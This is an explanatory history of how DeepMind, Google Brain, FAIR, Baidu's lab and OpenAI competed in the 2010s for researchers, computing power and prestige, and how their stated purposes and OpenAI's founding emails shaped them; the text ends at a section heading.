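# How rivalry and stated purpose shaped the leading AI labs

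## Which labs led AI research in the 2010s, and what did they say they were for?

Five labs led artificial intelligence (AI) research in the 2010s. DeepMind, in London, and OpenAI, in San Francisco, began as separate organisations. Google Brain, Facebook AI Research and the Silicon Valley lab of the Chinese search company Baidu were parts of large internet firms. All five used similar methods and tried to hire many of the same people, but they gave different reasons for existing. DeepMind and OpenAI said they aimed to build machines as generally capable as humans, for everyone's benefit. The other three spoke mostly of scientific progress or better products. Rivalry among the labs later changed how they organised themselves, what they published and what they promised about safety.

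### Deep learning and the arrival of company money

Deep learning is a way of making a computer do a task by training it on examples instead of writing out the rules. It uses a neural network, a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, arranged in layers. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. To train a network on photographs, an engineer feeds in each picture as a grid of numbers. Each layer transforms what it receives and passes the result on, and the last layer produces a guess, such as "dog". A training program then measures how far the guess was from the right label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network can label pictures that were not in the training set. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding statement that engineers now designed structures that could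 "twist themselves into a wide range of algorithms" depending on the data, instead of writing a new algorithm for each problem.

Neural networks were decades old, and for most of that time they had worked poorly on hard problems. The ImageNet competition changed opinion of them. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest in which programs trained on about 1.2 million pictures and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program scored an error when the right label was missing from its five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a deep neural network that had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which used older methods. They had trained the network in about a week on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video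 games.

Internet companies could see that the method behind that result might also recognise speech, translate text or pick advertisements if given different data. They could also see that it improved with more data and computing, and they had more of both than any university. Google hired all three authors within months. The processing power used to train and run such systems, which researchers call *compute*, grew over the decade from a minor expense into one of an AI lab's largest.

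Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly an AI able to do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess program that can do nothing else. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) require only that a system reason across a wide range of domains, even if it is not very sophisticated. OpenAI's founders wrote of "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". So a lab could truthfully say it was working on AGI and mean something much weaker than a machine able to replace the lab's staff.

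A lab's legal form also affects its freedom and its funding. A corporate research lab is a department or subsidiary of a firm. Its scientists may publish freely and choose many of their own problems, but the parent company funds them and can withdraw its support. A nonprofit has no shareholders, its donors get no share of any surplus, and its directors must spend its money on its declared purpose. This gives a nonprofit more freedom over its aims but makes it much harder to raise large sums.

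### Five labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. They wanted to build a general-purpose system from the start, and they began with Atari video games. By 2013 their program could beat human players at Pong and Breakout. It took only the pixels on the screen as input and learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. DeepMind's early money came from wealthy technology investors. According to the magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, it raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Google bought the company in January 2014. Reported prices range from $400 million in some press reports to $600 million in the article and $650 million in Fitzgerald and colleagues.

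Hassabis said DeepMind's aim was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", a phrase the lab used for years. IBTimes UK reported him using it at a Google event after the sale, where he also compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and said it had over 100 research scientists. *DeepMind*, an entry in the member list of the industry-backed Partnership on AI, describes the lab as "on a scientific mission to push the boundaries of AI" and classifies it as "For-Profit".

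Google already had its own lab, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng had started as a project within the company in 2011 to find out what very large neural networks could do with Google's computers. Its motto was "Make machines intelligent. Improve people's lives." Google used the team's work in its speech recognition and translation, and the researchers also published many papers. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, which credits Brain with work on robotics, image generation and speech systems for people with speech impairments. The merged lab now says it wants AI to benefit everyone and help with humanity's biggest challenges, which is closer to DeepMind's old language than to Brain's.

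Facebook opened Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun announced a long-term goal of "bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" and insisted on open publication. Baidu followed in May 2014 with a lab in Sunnyvale, California, and hired Ng, by then well known for Google Brain, to lead its research. The lab worked on speech recognition and other technology that Baidu could offer to hundreds of millions of users.

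OpenAI came last, on 11 December 2015. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, of Tesla and SpaceX. Sutskever, who had worked on the ImageNet result, was research director. The founders were partly reacting to Google and DeepMind, but they named no rival in their statement. In it they promised to work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to encourage researchers to publish, and to share any patents with the world. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that technology giants had banded together to "invest" $1 billion. OpenAI more carefully said that its backers, among them Altman, Musk, Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had "committed" that sum as donors, and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

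Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced that statement on the day of the launch for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. In her copy, OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's site, the phrase now ends at "as possible". The change is small and may have an innocent explanation, but the current wording no longer makes safety a limit on distribution.

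| Lab | Founded | Owner | Early funding | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010, London | Its founders and investors; Google from January 2014 | Technology investors, then Google | "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else" |
| Google Brain | 2011, California | Google | Google's research budget | "Make machines intelligent. Improve people's lives." |
| Facebook AI Research | 2013, New York and California | Facebook | Facebook's research budget | "bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" |
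| Baidu Silicon Valley AI Lab | 2014, California | Baidu | Baidu's research budget | Technology for hundreds of millions of users (paraphrase) |
| OpenAI | 2015, San Francisco | None (nonprofit) | Donors' pledges of $1 billion | "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" |

Other labs were also important. Microsoft had employed AI researchers since the 1990s, and in 2017 it brought more than 100 of them into a new group, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues, who also list labs at Tencent and Uber.

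### Purpose and danger

The labs described three different purposes. DeepMind and OpenAI said they would build AGI and make sure it turned out well for humanity. FAIR said it would advance the science of AI in the open. Google Brain and Baidu emphasized improving their company's products. No lab kept strictly to one purpose. OpenAI also promised to publish openly, and Google Brain published like a university department.

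Each account came with an idea of what could go wrong. For someone who expects AGI within a few decades, the main danger is the machine itself, or whoever controls it, and it matters a great deal which lab builds it first. Legg expected it that soon, and at the end of 2011 he gave a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AGI with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* highlights an interview he gave to the web forum LessWrong earlier that year, when DeepMind was months old. Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he did not think anybody had a good answer. He also ranked AI as his top risk for the century.

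DeepMind's backers had opposite fears about AGI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, told a physics conference in Copenhagen in August 2011 that an AI superior to humans would wipe them out, according to the physics blog Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Thiel said in a 2009 talk that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline, according to *DeepMind and Google*. The Singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes explosive. DeepMind's stated purpose was broad enough to accommodate both men's views.

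Musk had invested in DeepMind too. In 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and compared building it to "summoning the demon". In a live broadcast in July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would prevent car crashes and help doctors diagnose disease, and that slowing it down would delay those benefits. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Ng had said much the same as Zuckerberg while at Baidu. Fitzgerald and colleagues quote him as saying that "fears about AI and killer robots are overblown" and that Baidu took safety and ethics seriously.

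The two sides were partly talking about different systems. Zuckerberg's examples were narrow systems that already existed or soon would, and his argument is reasonable for those, since a better diagnostic tool saves lives without threatening anyone's survival. Musk and Legg were talking about AGI, and the benefits of safer cars are little evidence about its risks. The disagreement depended more on how near AGI was, which nobody in 2017 could settle, than on anything Zuckerberg or Musk said about cars. Each man's position also suited his interests. Zuckerberg's company was putting AI into its products, and Musk had co-founded a lab whose appeal to donors and recruits depended on the danger being real. Both may have been sincere, but their interests are a reason to look for other evidence of what the labs believed.

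### Two counts of AGI projects

Two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, show how common such statements of purpose were. One, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), tried to list every active AGI project in the world. Baum searched 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference papers, two online lists and the web, and added what he already knew. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

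Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020, adding searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years. They then categorized each project based on what it had published. A goal was "humanitarian" if the project said that its AGI would benefit humanity as a whole, and "intellectualist" if the aim was knowledge or the achievement itself. A project could have several goals. Only explicit statements counted, so a company selling AI software was labeled "profit" only if it said that profit was its aim. On safety, "active" meant a dedicated effort, "moderate" meant that the project acknowledged the issue, and "dismissive" meant that it argued the concerns were misguided.

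The rules had changed a little since 2017, so they also recoded Baum's original 45 projects and added 25 he had missed. The table gives all three sets.

| | Baum's 45 projects, recoded | 70 projects now known from 2017 | 72 projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist goal | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate on safety | 4 | 11 | 12 |
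| Dismissive of safety | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No stance found | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Based in private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Based in academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |

Most of the apparent shift from intellectualist to humanitarian goals over the three years between the first and last columns comes from the wider search, which found small private companies. The second and third columns use the same search, and between them the number of humanitarian projects rises only from 33 to 38. The link between a project's goal and its type of institution is firmer. In 2020, 26 of the 45 corporate projects stated humanitarian goals, and 12 of the 15 academic ones stated intellectualist goals. Only three projects stated that they sought profit, though Fitzgerald and colleagues presume that many more did seek it.

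The safety figures need some care, because a project could count as "active" on little evidence. DeepMind qualified through its joint research with OpenAI on long-term safety. But a small American company called Cognitive Science & Solutions qualified with a slogan about "Trustworthy AI", and Cyc, a long-running project to encode common sense, qualified because a partner's website claimed that Cyc's software can justify its conclusions. Facebook's entry, a project called CommAI, counts as moderate because Facebook had helped to found the Partnership on AI. Eighteen is therefore a generous count of projects doing safety research like DeepMind's, though it may also miss projects that worked on safety and published nothing about it.

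The surveys also leave out much of the deep learning research that defined the decade. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded deep learning projects unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine. They included DeepMind, OpenAI, CommAI and Baidu's research group but excluded Google Brain as a narrow-AI lab, although it was at least as strong as most of them. They searched only in English and treat their count of 72 projects as a lower bound.

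Wanting to benefit humanity was common among AGI projects. Of the 38 in the survey that stated this aim, at least half had no more than about 15 full-time staff. Only four projects in the survey counted as large: DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain. The aim alone cannot have put DeepMind and OpenAI ahead, since dozens of obscure projects shared it.

Fitzgerald and colleagues took the shared goals, and ties such as the DeepMind–OpenAI collaboration, as signs of a community working at least partly together, in which a risky race might be avoidable. They acknowledged that published goals can hide disagreements or self-interest. A survey of websites cannot show whether the leaders of these labs trusted one another.

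### How far to trust the histories

The best-known source on private conduct is a lawsuit. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made public emails that he, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had exchanged in OpenAI's first years. OpenAI published more of them on its website to answer him. The emails are good evidence of what their writers proposed before anyone knew how things would turn out. They are weaker evidence of what the writers believed, because the writers were often trying to persuade a donor or a recruit. The parties to a lawsuit also choose which messages to put forward, and conversations by phone or over dinner leave no written record.

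Books by journalists fill some of those gaps. Cade Metz, who covered AI for *Wired* and then *The New York Times*, based *Genius Makers* (2021) on hundreds of interviews with researchers and executives. It covers the widest range of people and companies, including Hinton, Google, Facebook and Baidu as well as DeepMind and OpenAI. Because it came out before ChatGPT, Metz could not arrange the story around OpenAI's later success. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote *Supremacy* (2024) with knowledge of that success, drawing on interviews with current and former staff. Her book follows Altman and Hassabis as rivals, which makes the story clear but can make decisions with several causes seem driven by their rivalry.

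Two 2025 books about OpenAI draw on different sources. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed Altman, his family and his colleagues for *The Optimist*, her biography of him. Karen Hao had reported from inside OpenAI's office in 2019 for *MIT Technology Review*, but the company declined to cooperate with her on *Empire of AI*, and she relied on internal documents and dozens of current and former employees. Hagey can report what Altman says he was thinking, while Hao has more from people who left unhappy, who may know things Altman would not volunteer but may also hold grudges. Events on which the two books agree probably happened.

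Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Hassabis, similar to Hagey's of Altman, and draws on long interviews with Hassabis. It is valuable on DeepMind's dealings with Google because no court has released a comparable set of emails about them. But it relies mainly on Hassabis's own account of his motives, sometimes given more than ten years after the events. Most of the sources for *DeepMind and Google*, by contrast, spoke anonymously because they had no authority to talk about the company, so readers cannot tell what stake they had in the story.

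The sources cover some labs better than others. A lawsuit and several books document OpenAI, and DeepMind has a biographer. Google Brain and Baidu's lab are covered mostly by their own publications and parts of Metz's book. An account of rivalry in this decade will therefore tend to focus on Musk, Altman and Hassabis, and leave out whatever happened between departments at Google or inside Baidu.

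## What did the labs compete for?

The labs competed mainly for researchers, computing power and scientific prestige, and success with any of them made the others easier to get. Well-known researchers produced results that attracted more researchers. A large computer let a lab run experiments that nobody else could, which was a reason to work there. All of this took money, and Google, Facebook and Baidu had plenty, so OpenAI in particular needed to offer something other than money.

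### Three researchers for $44 million

After the 2012 ImageNet contest, Baidu was the first company to try to hire Hinton, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, an online article that draws on Metz's *Genius Makers*. Hinton suspected that other companies would pay too. He, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company, DNNresearch, with no product and no other staff, so that a buyer would get all three together. They auctioned it that December at Lake Tahoe during NIPS, the field's main annual conference.

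Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. Coinlive's *2012 180 days that changed the destiny of mankind*, a second-hand account on a cryptocurrency news site, gives the opening price as $12 million and the minimum raise as $1 million. DeepMind, barely two years old, could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out, and Microsoft followed later. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person. Hinton then stopped the auction and chose Google, although Baidu might have paid more. In Metz's account, Hinton cared more about where the three of them would work than about a higher price.

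Google also offered Hinton computing power that no university and few companies could match. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton, "Would you like to run models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's?" Norvig said that Hinton found this attractive.

### The bidding for DeepMind

Facebook and Google then competed for DeepMind itself. Facebook held talks with the company in 2013 that fell through, and Google bought it in January 2014. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, reportedly led the purchase himself (Silicon Republic, *Google acquires AI start-up DeepMind Technologies for US$500m*, 2014). Musk also bid, according to a review in The Spectator of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. He may also have helped to start Google's interest by boasting to Page about his own investment in DeepMind, according to *Book review*,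 a review of the same biography on the web forum LessWrong.

Outsiders wondered what Google had paid for when it bought DeepMind. Braun (2014), a machine-learning researcher, looked up some of DeepMind's staff and concluded on his blog that month that it had "a very strong talent pool", with many senior researchers. Google held $56.5 billion in cash, according to eWeek's *Google Adds Yet Another AI Acquisition in UK’s DeepMind* (2014), so even the highest reported price, $650 million, was only about 1 per cent of its cash.

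Facebook had offered more money than Google, according to *Book review*. Hassabis turned it down after talking to Zuckerberg and deciding that he could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Zuckerberg, however, has credited Hassabis with using Facebook to get a better deal out of Google, Business Insider reports. Both accounts may be true, since a founder can prefer one buyer and still use another to raise the price. But each account also flatters the man giving it a little. Hassabis comes across as putting his science before money, and Zuckerberg as losing only because a clever negotiator had already chosen Google.

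If Facebook did bid higher, price alone did not decide the sale. Google also accepted conditions on how it would use and oversee DeepMind's technology, and these may have mattered as much as Hassabis's opinion of Zuckerberg. Hassabis did not have to give up wealth for his purpose, since his share of the sale came to $136 million, according to The Spectator.

Large companies still buy smaller ones partly for the people in them. In 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, agreed to take a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg seemed to see the stake and Scale's 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, as a "secret weapon".

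### What researchers earned, and what they gave up

Companies rarely publish what they offer individual researchers. But on 21 February 2016, when OpenAI was about to make its first offers since its launch, Brockman emailed Musk a list of what its recruits were earning or had heard from other labs.

| Lab | Who | Pay or offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | New recruits | $175,000 salary plus a $125,000 bonus, or shares of equal value |
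| OpenAI | Founding team | $275,000 salary plus shares in Y Combinator's start-ups |
| DeepMind | John Schulman | $250,000 in all; he thought he could easily get $300,000 |
| Google | Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash plus $600,000 in stock |
| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook AI Research | Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million, a verbal offer only |
| Apple | Unnamed candidates | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |

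These figures probably came from the candidates themselves, who had a reason to inflate them, and Zaremba had no letter to support his. But the gap between OpenAI and the large American companies is too wide for a little exaggeration to explain. DeepMind also offered little, which suggests that it too relied on people wanting to work there for reasons other than pay.

A stated purpose can help a lab hire researchers for less than its rivals would pay them. If a researcher who could earn $800,000 a year at Facebook accepts $300,000 from OpenAI, something about the OpenAI job must be worth at least $500,000 a year to her. That may include a belief that the lab will do good, but also the freedom to publish or the chance to work with particular colleagues, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the mission. Whatever her reasons, OpenAI gets a researcher it could not have afforded if it had to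 match Facebook's salary.

Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs and told him that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Musk acknowledged in the draft that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and wrote that he hoped the goal and the structure would matter more to the best people. In the published statement, a remark that the work was difficult replaced the phrase about pay. Sutskever, whom OpenAI had recruited from Google, later said that he had turned down offers of several times the pay he accepted, and that others had done the same.

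OpenAI did not rely on its mission alone to keep staff. On the morning of its launch, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers the next day. DeepMind's people, he wrote, were "literally cornering people at NIPS". This was a rumour, and is weak evidence of what DeepMind did, but Altman took it seriously enough to propose raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. He thought the staff all cared about the mission, but that a raise would be "a good signal".

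By Brockman's account, OpenAI raised each salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. The raise took the founding team above DeepMind's $250,000, not counting any shares. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the original offer letter, which promised a 0.25 per cent share of each group of start-ups that Y Combinator funded while the researcher was there. The founding team could swap this for a $125,000 yearly bonus, which brought their pay to about $400,000.

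So OpenAI's purpose let it pay researchers much less than Google and Facebook would have, but apparently no less than DeepMind would have. A plausible reason is that researchers who wanted to build AGI for everyone's benefit could pursue that aim at either DeepMind or OpenAI, and could then choose between them on salary. Facebook and Google Brain didn't promise to pursue that aim, so they had to pay more to people who cared about it.

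Goodfellow's case further weakens the idea of a discount. He had invented a well-known method for generating realistic images, and Brockman called him the best person at Google Brain. He told OpenAI that money was not his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could buy a house near San Francisco. OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 lists his pay as $819,862, according to Siviq, a website that republishes such filings. He had joined in March, so he received more from the nonprofit in ten months than the $765,000 a year he had been getting at Google. His base salary was $208,243, and most of the rest was presumably a signing bonus. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) says that OpenAI's reported figures include signing bonuses. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months.

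Sutskever received $1,912,282 in the same year. He spoke of offers several times higher. If he was comparing them with that figure, they were worth around $4 million or more, but he may have been thinking of the lower salary he first agreed to. OpenAI employed 52 people in 2016 and spent a little over $7 million on pay and benefits, more than a third of which went to Sutskever and Goodfellow.

Brockman had wanted to keep salaries mostly flat. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the size of the pay cut. Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm, and suggested telling Tulloch to come only if he was excited enough to take the cut. Musk answered that OpenAI should offer more. He wrote that without the best people, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Tulloch stayed at Facebook for several more years.

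A famous researcher was worth so much partly because others would follow. "You are hiring everyone they attract," Chris Nicholson, the head of the AI start-up Skymind, told Metz, and the employer also gets the publicity. Researchers were also scarce. Element AI, a Canadian lab, estimated in 2018 that 22,000 people in the world could do serious AI research. Differences in pay have since become far larger. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* roughly estimates pay at $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for a star at a leading lab.

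### Computing power

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk in an email that powerful ideas came from top people, and that huge computer clusters were well worth having but less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and in another email he attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI (2024) published both emails.

His reason was a technical change. Engineers train neural networks on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. For years they could not easily spread a single training run over many machines. A company with thousands of GPUs could run many experiments at once, but none bigger than a university could manage. Then several research groups worked out how to use hundreds of GPUs for one run. A rich lab could now finish an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Sutskever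 estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times bigger.

Sutskever thought that, in practice, a lab could not make up for a small cluster by waiting longer for its results. He wrote that July that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers running longer experiments could no longer keep everything in their heads and improve on what they had done.

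In the same email, he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook AI Research had 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. He believed DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work and had rented another 5,000 from Brain for its Go-playing program.

These figures are a rival's guesses. Sutskever had worked at Google Brain until late 2015 and may have known more than most outsiders, but he gave no source, and he was writing to a donor whose money he wanted for GPUs. He also counted all GPUs as equal and left out TPUs, the chips Google had designed for its own neural networks. Still, even if he had overestimated Brain's stock tenfold, Brain would have had over 16 times as many GPUs as OpenAI.

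Sutskever wanted to reach 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost no more than $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. OpenAI's total spending was $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, according to the tax filings on Siviq. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Tesla, estimated DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding computing. OpenAI later took on investors because it needed more computing.

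Sutskever also proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", for example through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a hardware start-up. He thought that access might put OpenAI far ahead of everybody else. This ambition would have been ordinary for a company trying to win, but it was odd for a nonprofit that had promised eighteen months earlier to spread AI as widely as it could.

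DeepMind still had to compete for machines after Google bought it. Sutskever had heard that people at Google Brain used up the quotas of people at DeepMind by running neural networks. But DeepMind could at least rent machines from a parent that owned them. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), an article about Mallaby's biography, argues that the sale gave DeepMind a parent with almost unlimited cash, something OpenAI and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021) are "still scrambling for". The article has twelve years of hindsight, but Sutskever's figures from 2017 already suggested the same conclusion.

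### Prestige and public matches

A lab could use prestige to attract researchers or obtain computing. In February 2016 Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months. It should make "key talent around the world" take notice, but it did not have to be an enormous breakthrough.

In September of that year Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. In return OpenAI would try out Microsoft's AI software, promote it to other researchers and join in publicity for Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI was nine months old and had no products, so Microsoft was paying largely for OpenAI's name and staff. Musk replied that the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft then dropped the promotional duties, and Musk agreed on condition that Microsoft did not use the deal in its advertising. He wrote that it would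 be worth far more than $50 million for OpenAI not to look like part of Microsoft's marketing.

Games were a good way to earn prestige because anyone can understand who has won. Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory, has far too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to check them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was ahead, so it had to examine only a small fraction of the possibilities. It learned first from records of games between strong human players and then by playing against itself. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in Seoul.

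Facebook had also been working on Go. In late January 2016, Zuckerberg announced that his researchers were getting close to a program that could beat the best humans. Less than a day later, DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, five games to none.

OpenAI chose Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight across a map that each team can only partly see. It began with a program that played a much simpler version, with one player on each side. In July 2017 Brockman and Musk agreed to announce the program around The International, the game's yearly championship, when the audience would be largest. On 11 August the program beat the well-known professional Danil Ishutin live on stage. That night Musk called the result "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, meaning a change in its structure.

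OpenAI describes this as having beaten "the world's best players" at the one-on-one game. Three weeks before the match, Sutskever had reported that opponents could no longer exploit the program's weaknesses. But when OpenAI let the public play it at the championship, dozens of people beat it with strange tactics it hadn't learned to handle. In the full five-against-five game, OpenAI's program lost to professional teams in August 2018. It beat the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019, with a restricted choice of characters. DeepMind's result is more convincing because AlphaGo beat Lee at the ordinary game of Go, although OpenAI's game is in several ways harder for a computer.

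Both victories required a lot of computing. DeepMind rented 5,000 GPUs, if Sutskever was right, and each of OpenAI's Dota experiments used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for the simple version of the game. A lab without such resources could not easily win this sort of attention.

Researchers pay more attention to papers. On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google was first with 83. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT came next, with 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders 42 minutes later, commenting that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

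The chart was weak evidence for that. Karpathy called it an imperfect measure, since some companies care less than others about publishing. ICLR received more than 900 submissions that year, so Google's share was under a tenth, far below the "third of all research" that Karpathy credited it with later the same day. A count of submissions includes papers that the conference rejected, and it favours large organisations, which have more people to write them. It also gives every paper the same weight, so *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, would add only one to the count. Work that a lab has not written up is missed entirely. OpenAI's program had beaten Ishutin five months before Karpathy's email, but OpenAI did not publish its main paper on Dota until December 2019.

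### What happened to the universities

Much of the talent the labs competed for came from universities. Besides Hinton, Google had hired Sebastian Thrun, who worked on its self-driving car, Fernando Pereira of the University of Pennsylvania and Andrew Ng of Stanford for full-time or part-time jobs, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI paid Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist on leave from Berkeley, $425,000 for a little over half of 2016.

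Pay was one reason researchers left universities for companies. People with knowledge of the offers told Metz that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at the large technology companies. Universities could not match that. Sutskever's account of computing suggests that researchers also moved to get access to GPUs. As long as a company's GPUs only let it run more experiments, a professor with a good idea could still compete, but a professor who needed a single experiment 100 times larger had to join a company with enough GPUs to run it.

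A list of famous names does not show how many people left, and some who left kept ties to both places. Hinton worked at Google part-time, and Vision Systems Design's *Google buys into neural nets* reported that Google's purchase of his company included support for his graduate students in Toronto. LeCun kept his professorship in New York while he ran Facebook's lab. Abbeel left OpenAI with two colleagues to start a robotics company and later came back as a part-time adviser.

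Universities also kept producing a lot of research. In the count that alarmed Musk, the four American universities ranked behind Google had submitted a combined 80 to 120 papers, about as many as Google or more.

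## Why did fear of DeepMind and Google lead to a rival lab?

OpenAI's founders believed that somebody would build AGI whatever they did, and that Google would probably do it first. They did not trust Google with it, so they set out to build it themselves. Altman suggested this to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, more than six months before OpenAI's launch. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

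### From an email to a dinner

Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the 50 best people in the field. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, while the researchers earned what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

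On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the future would be safest if many people had the technology. It would start with seven to ten researchers in a spare Y Combinator building. Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

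The group of five never formed. Musk did not want to work with Gates, and Moskovitz gave money but little time, according to Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026), which draws on court filings. The plan was an odd response to the fear of one man controlling AGI, since it would have given control to four billionaires and Altman.

Altman was already recruiting. In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman recalls that he met Altman that spring while deciding to leave the payments company Stripe, and that Altman mentioned starting an AI lab through Y Combinator. In June Brockman asked him what the lab was for, and Altman said it was "to build safe human-level AI."

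About a month later Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park with guests including Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. In Brockman's account, they mostly discussed what sort of organisation could ensure that AI was beneficial. They agreed that it had to be a nonprofit, with no competing incentives to dilute its mission, and that it had to work at the cutting edge of research, which meant hiring the best researchers in the world. They concluded that building such a lab from nothing was "not obviously impossible". Because the lab had to be at the cutting edge, it would have to compete with Google, which a nonprofit trying to make AI safer could otherwise have avoided.

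Altman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that this dinner was one of many that summer, several of them with Musk, and that people have mythologised it. Writers often treat it as the start of OpenAI.

### Musk's quarrel with Page

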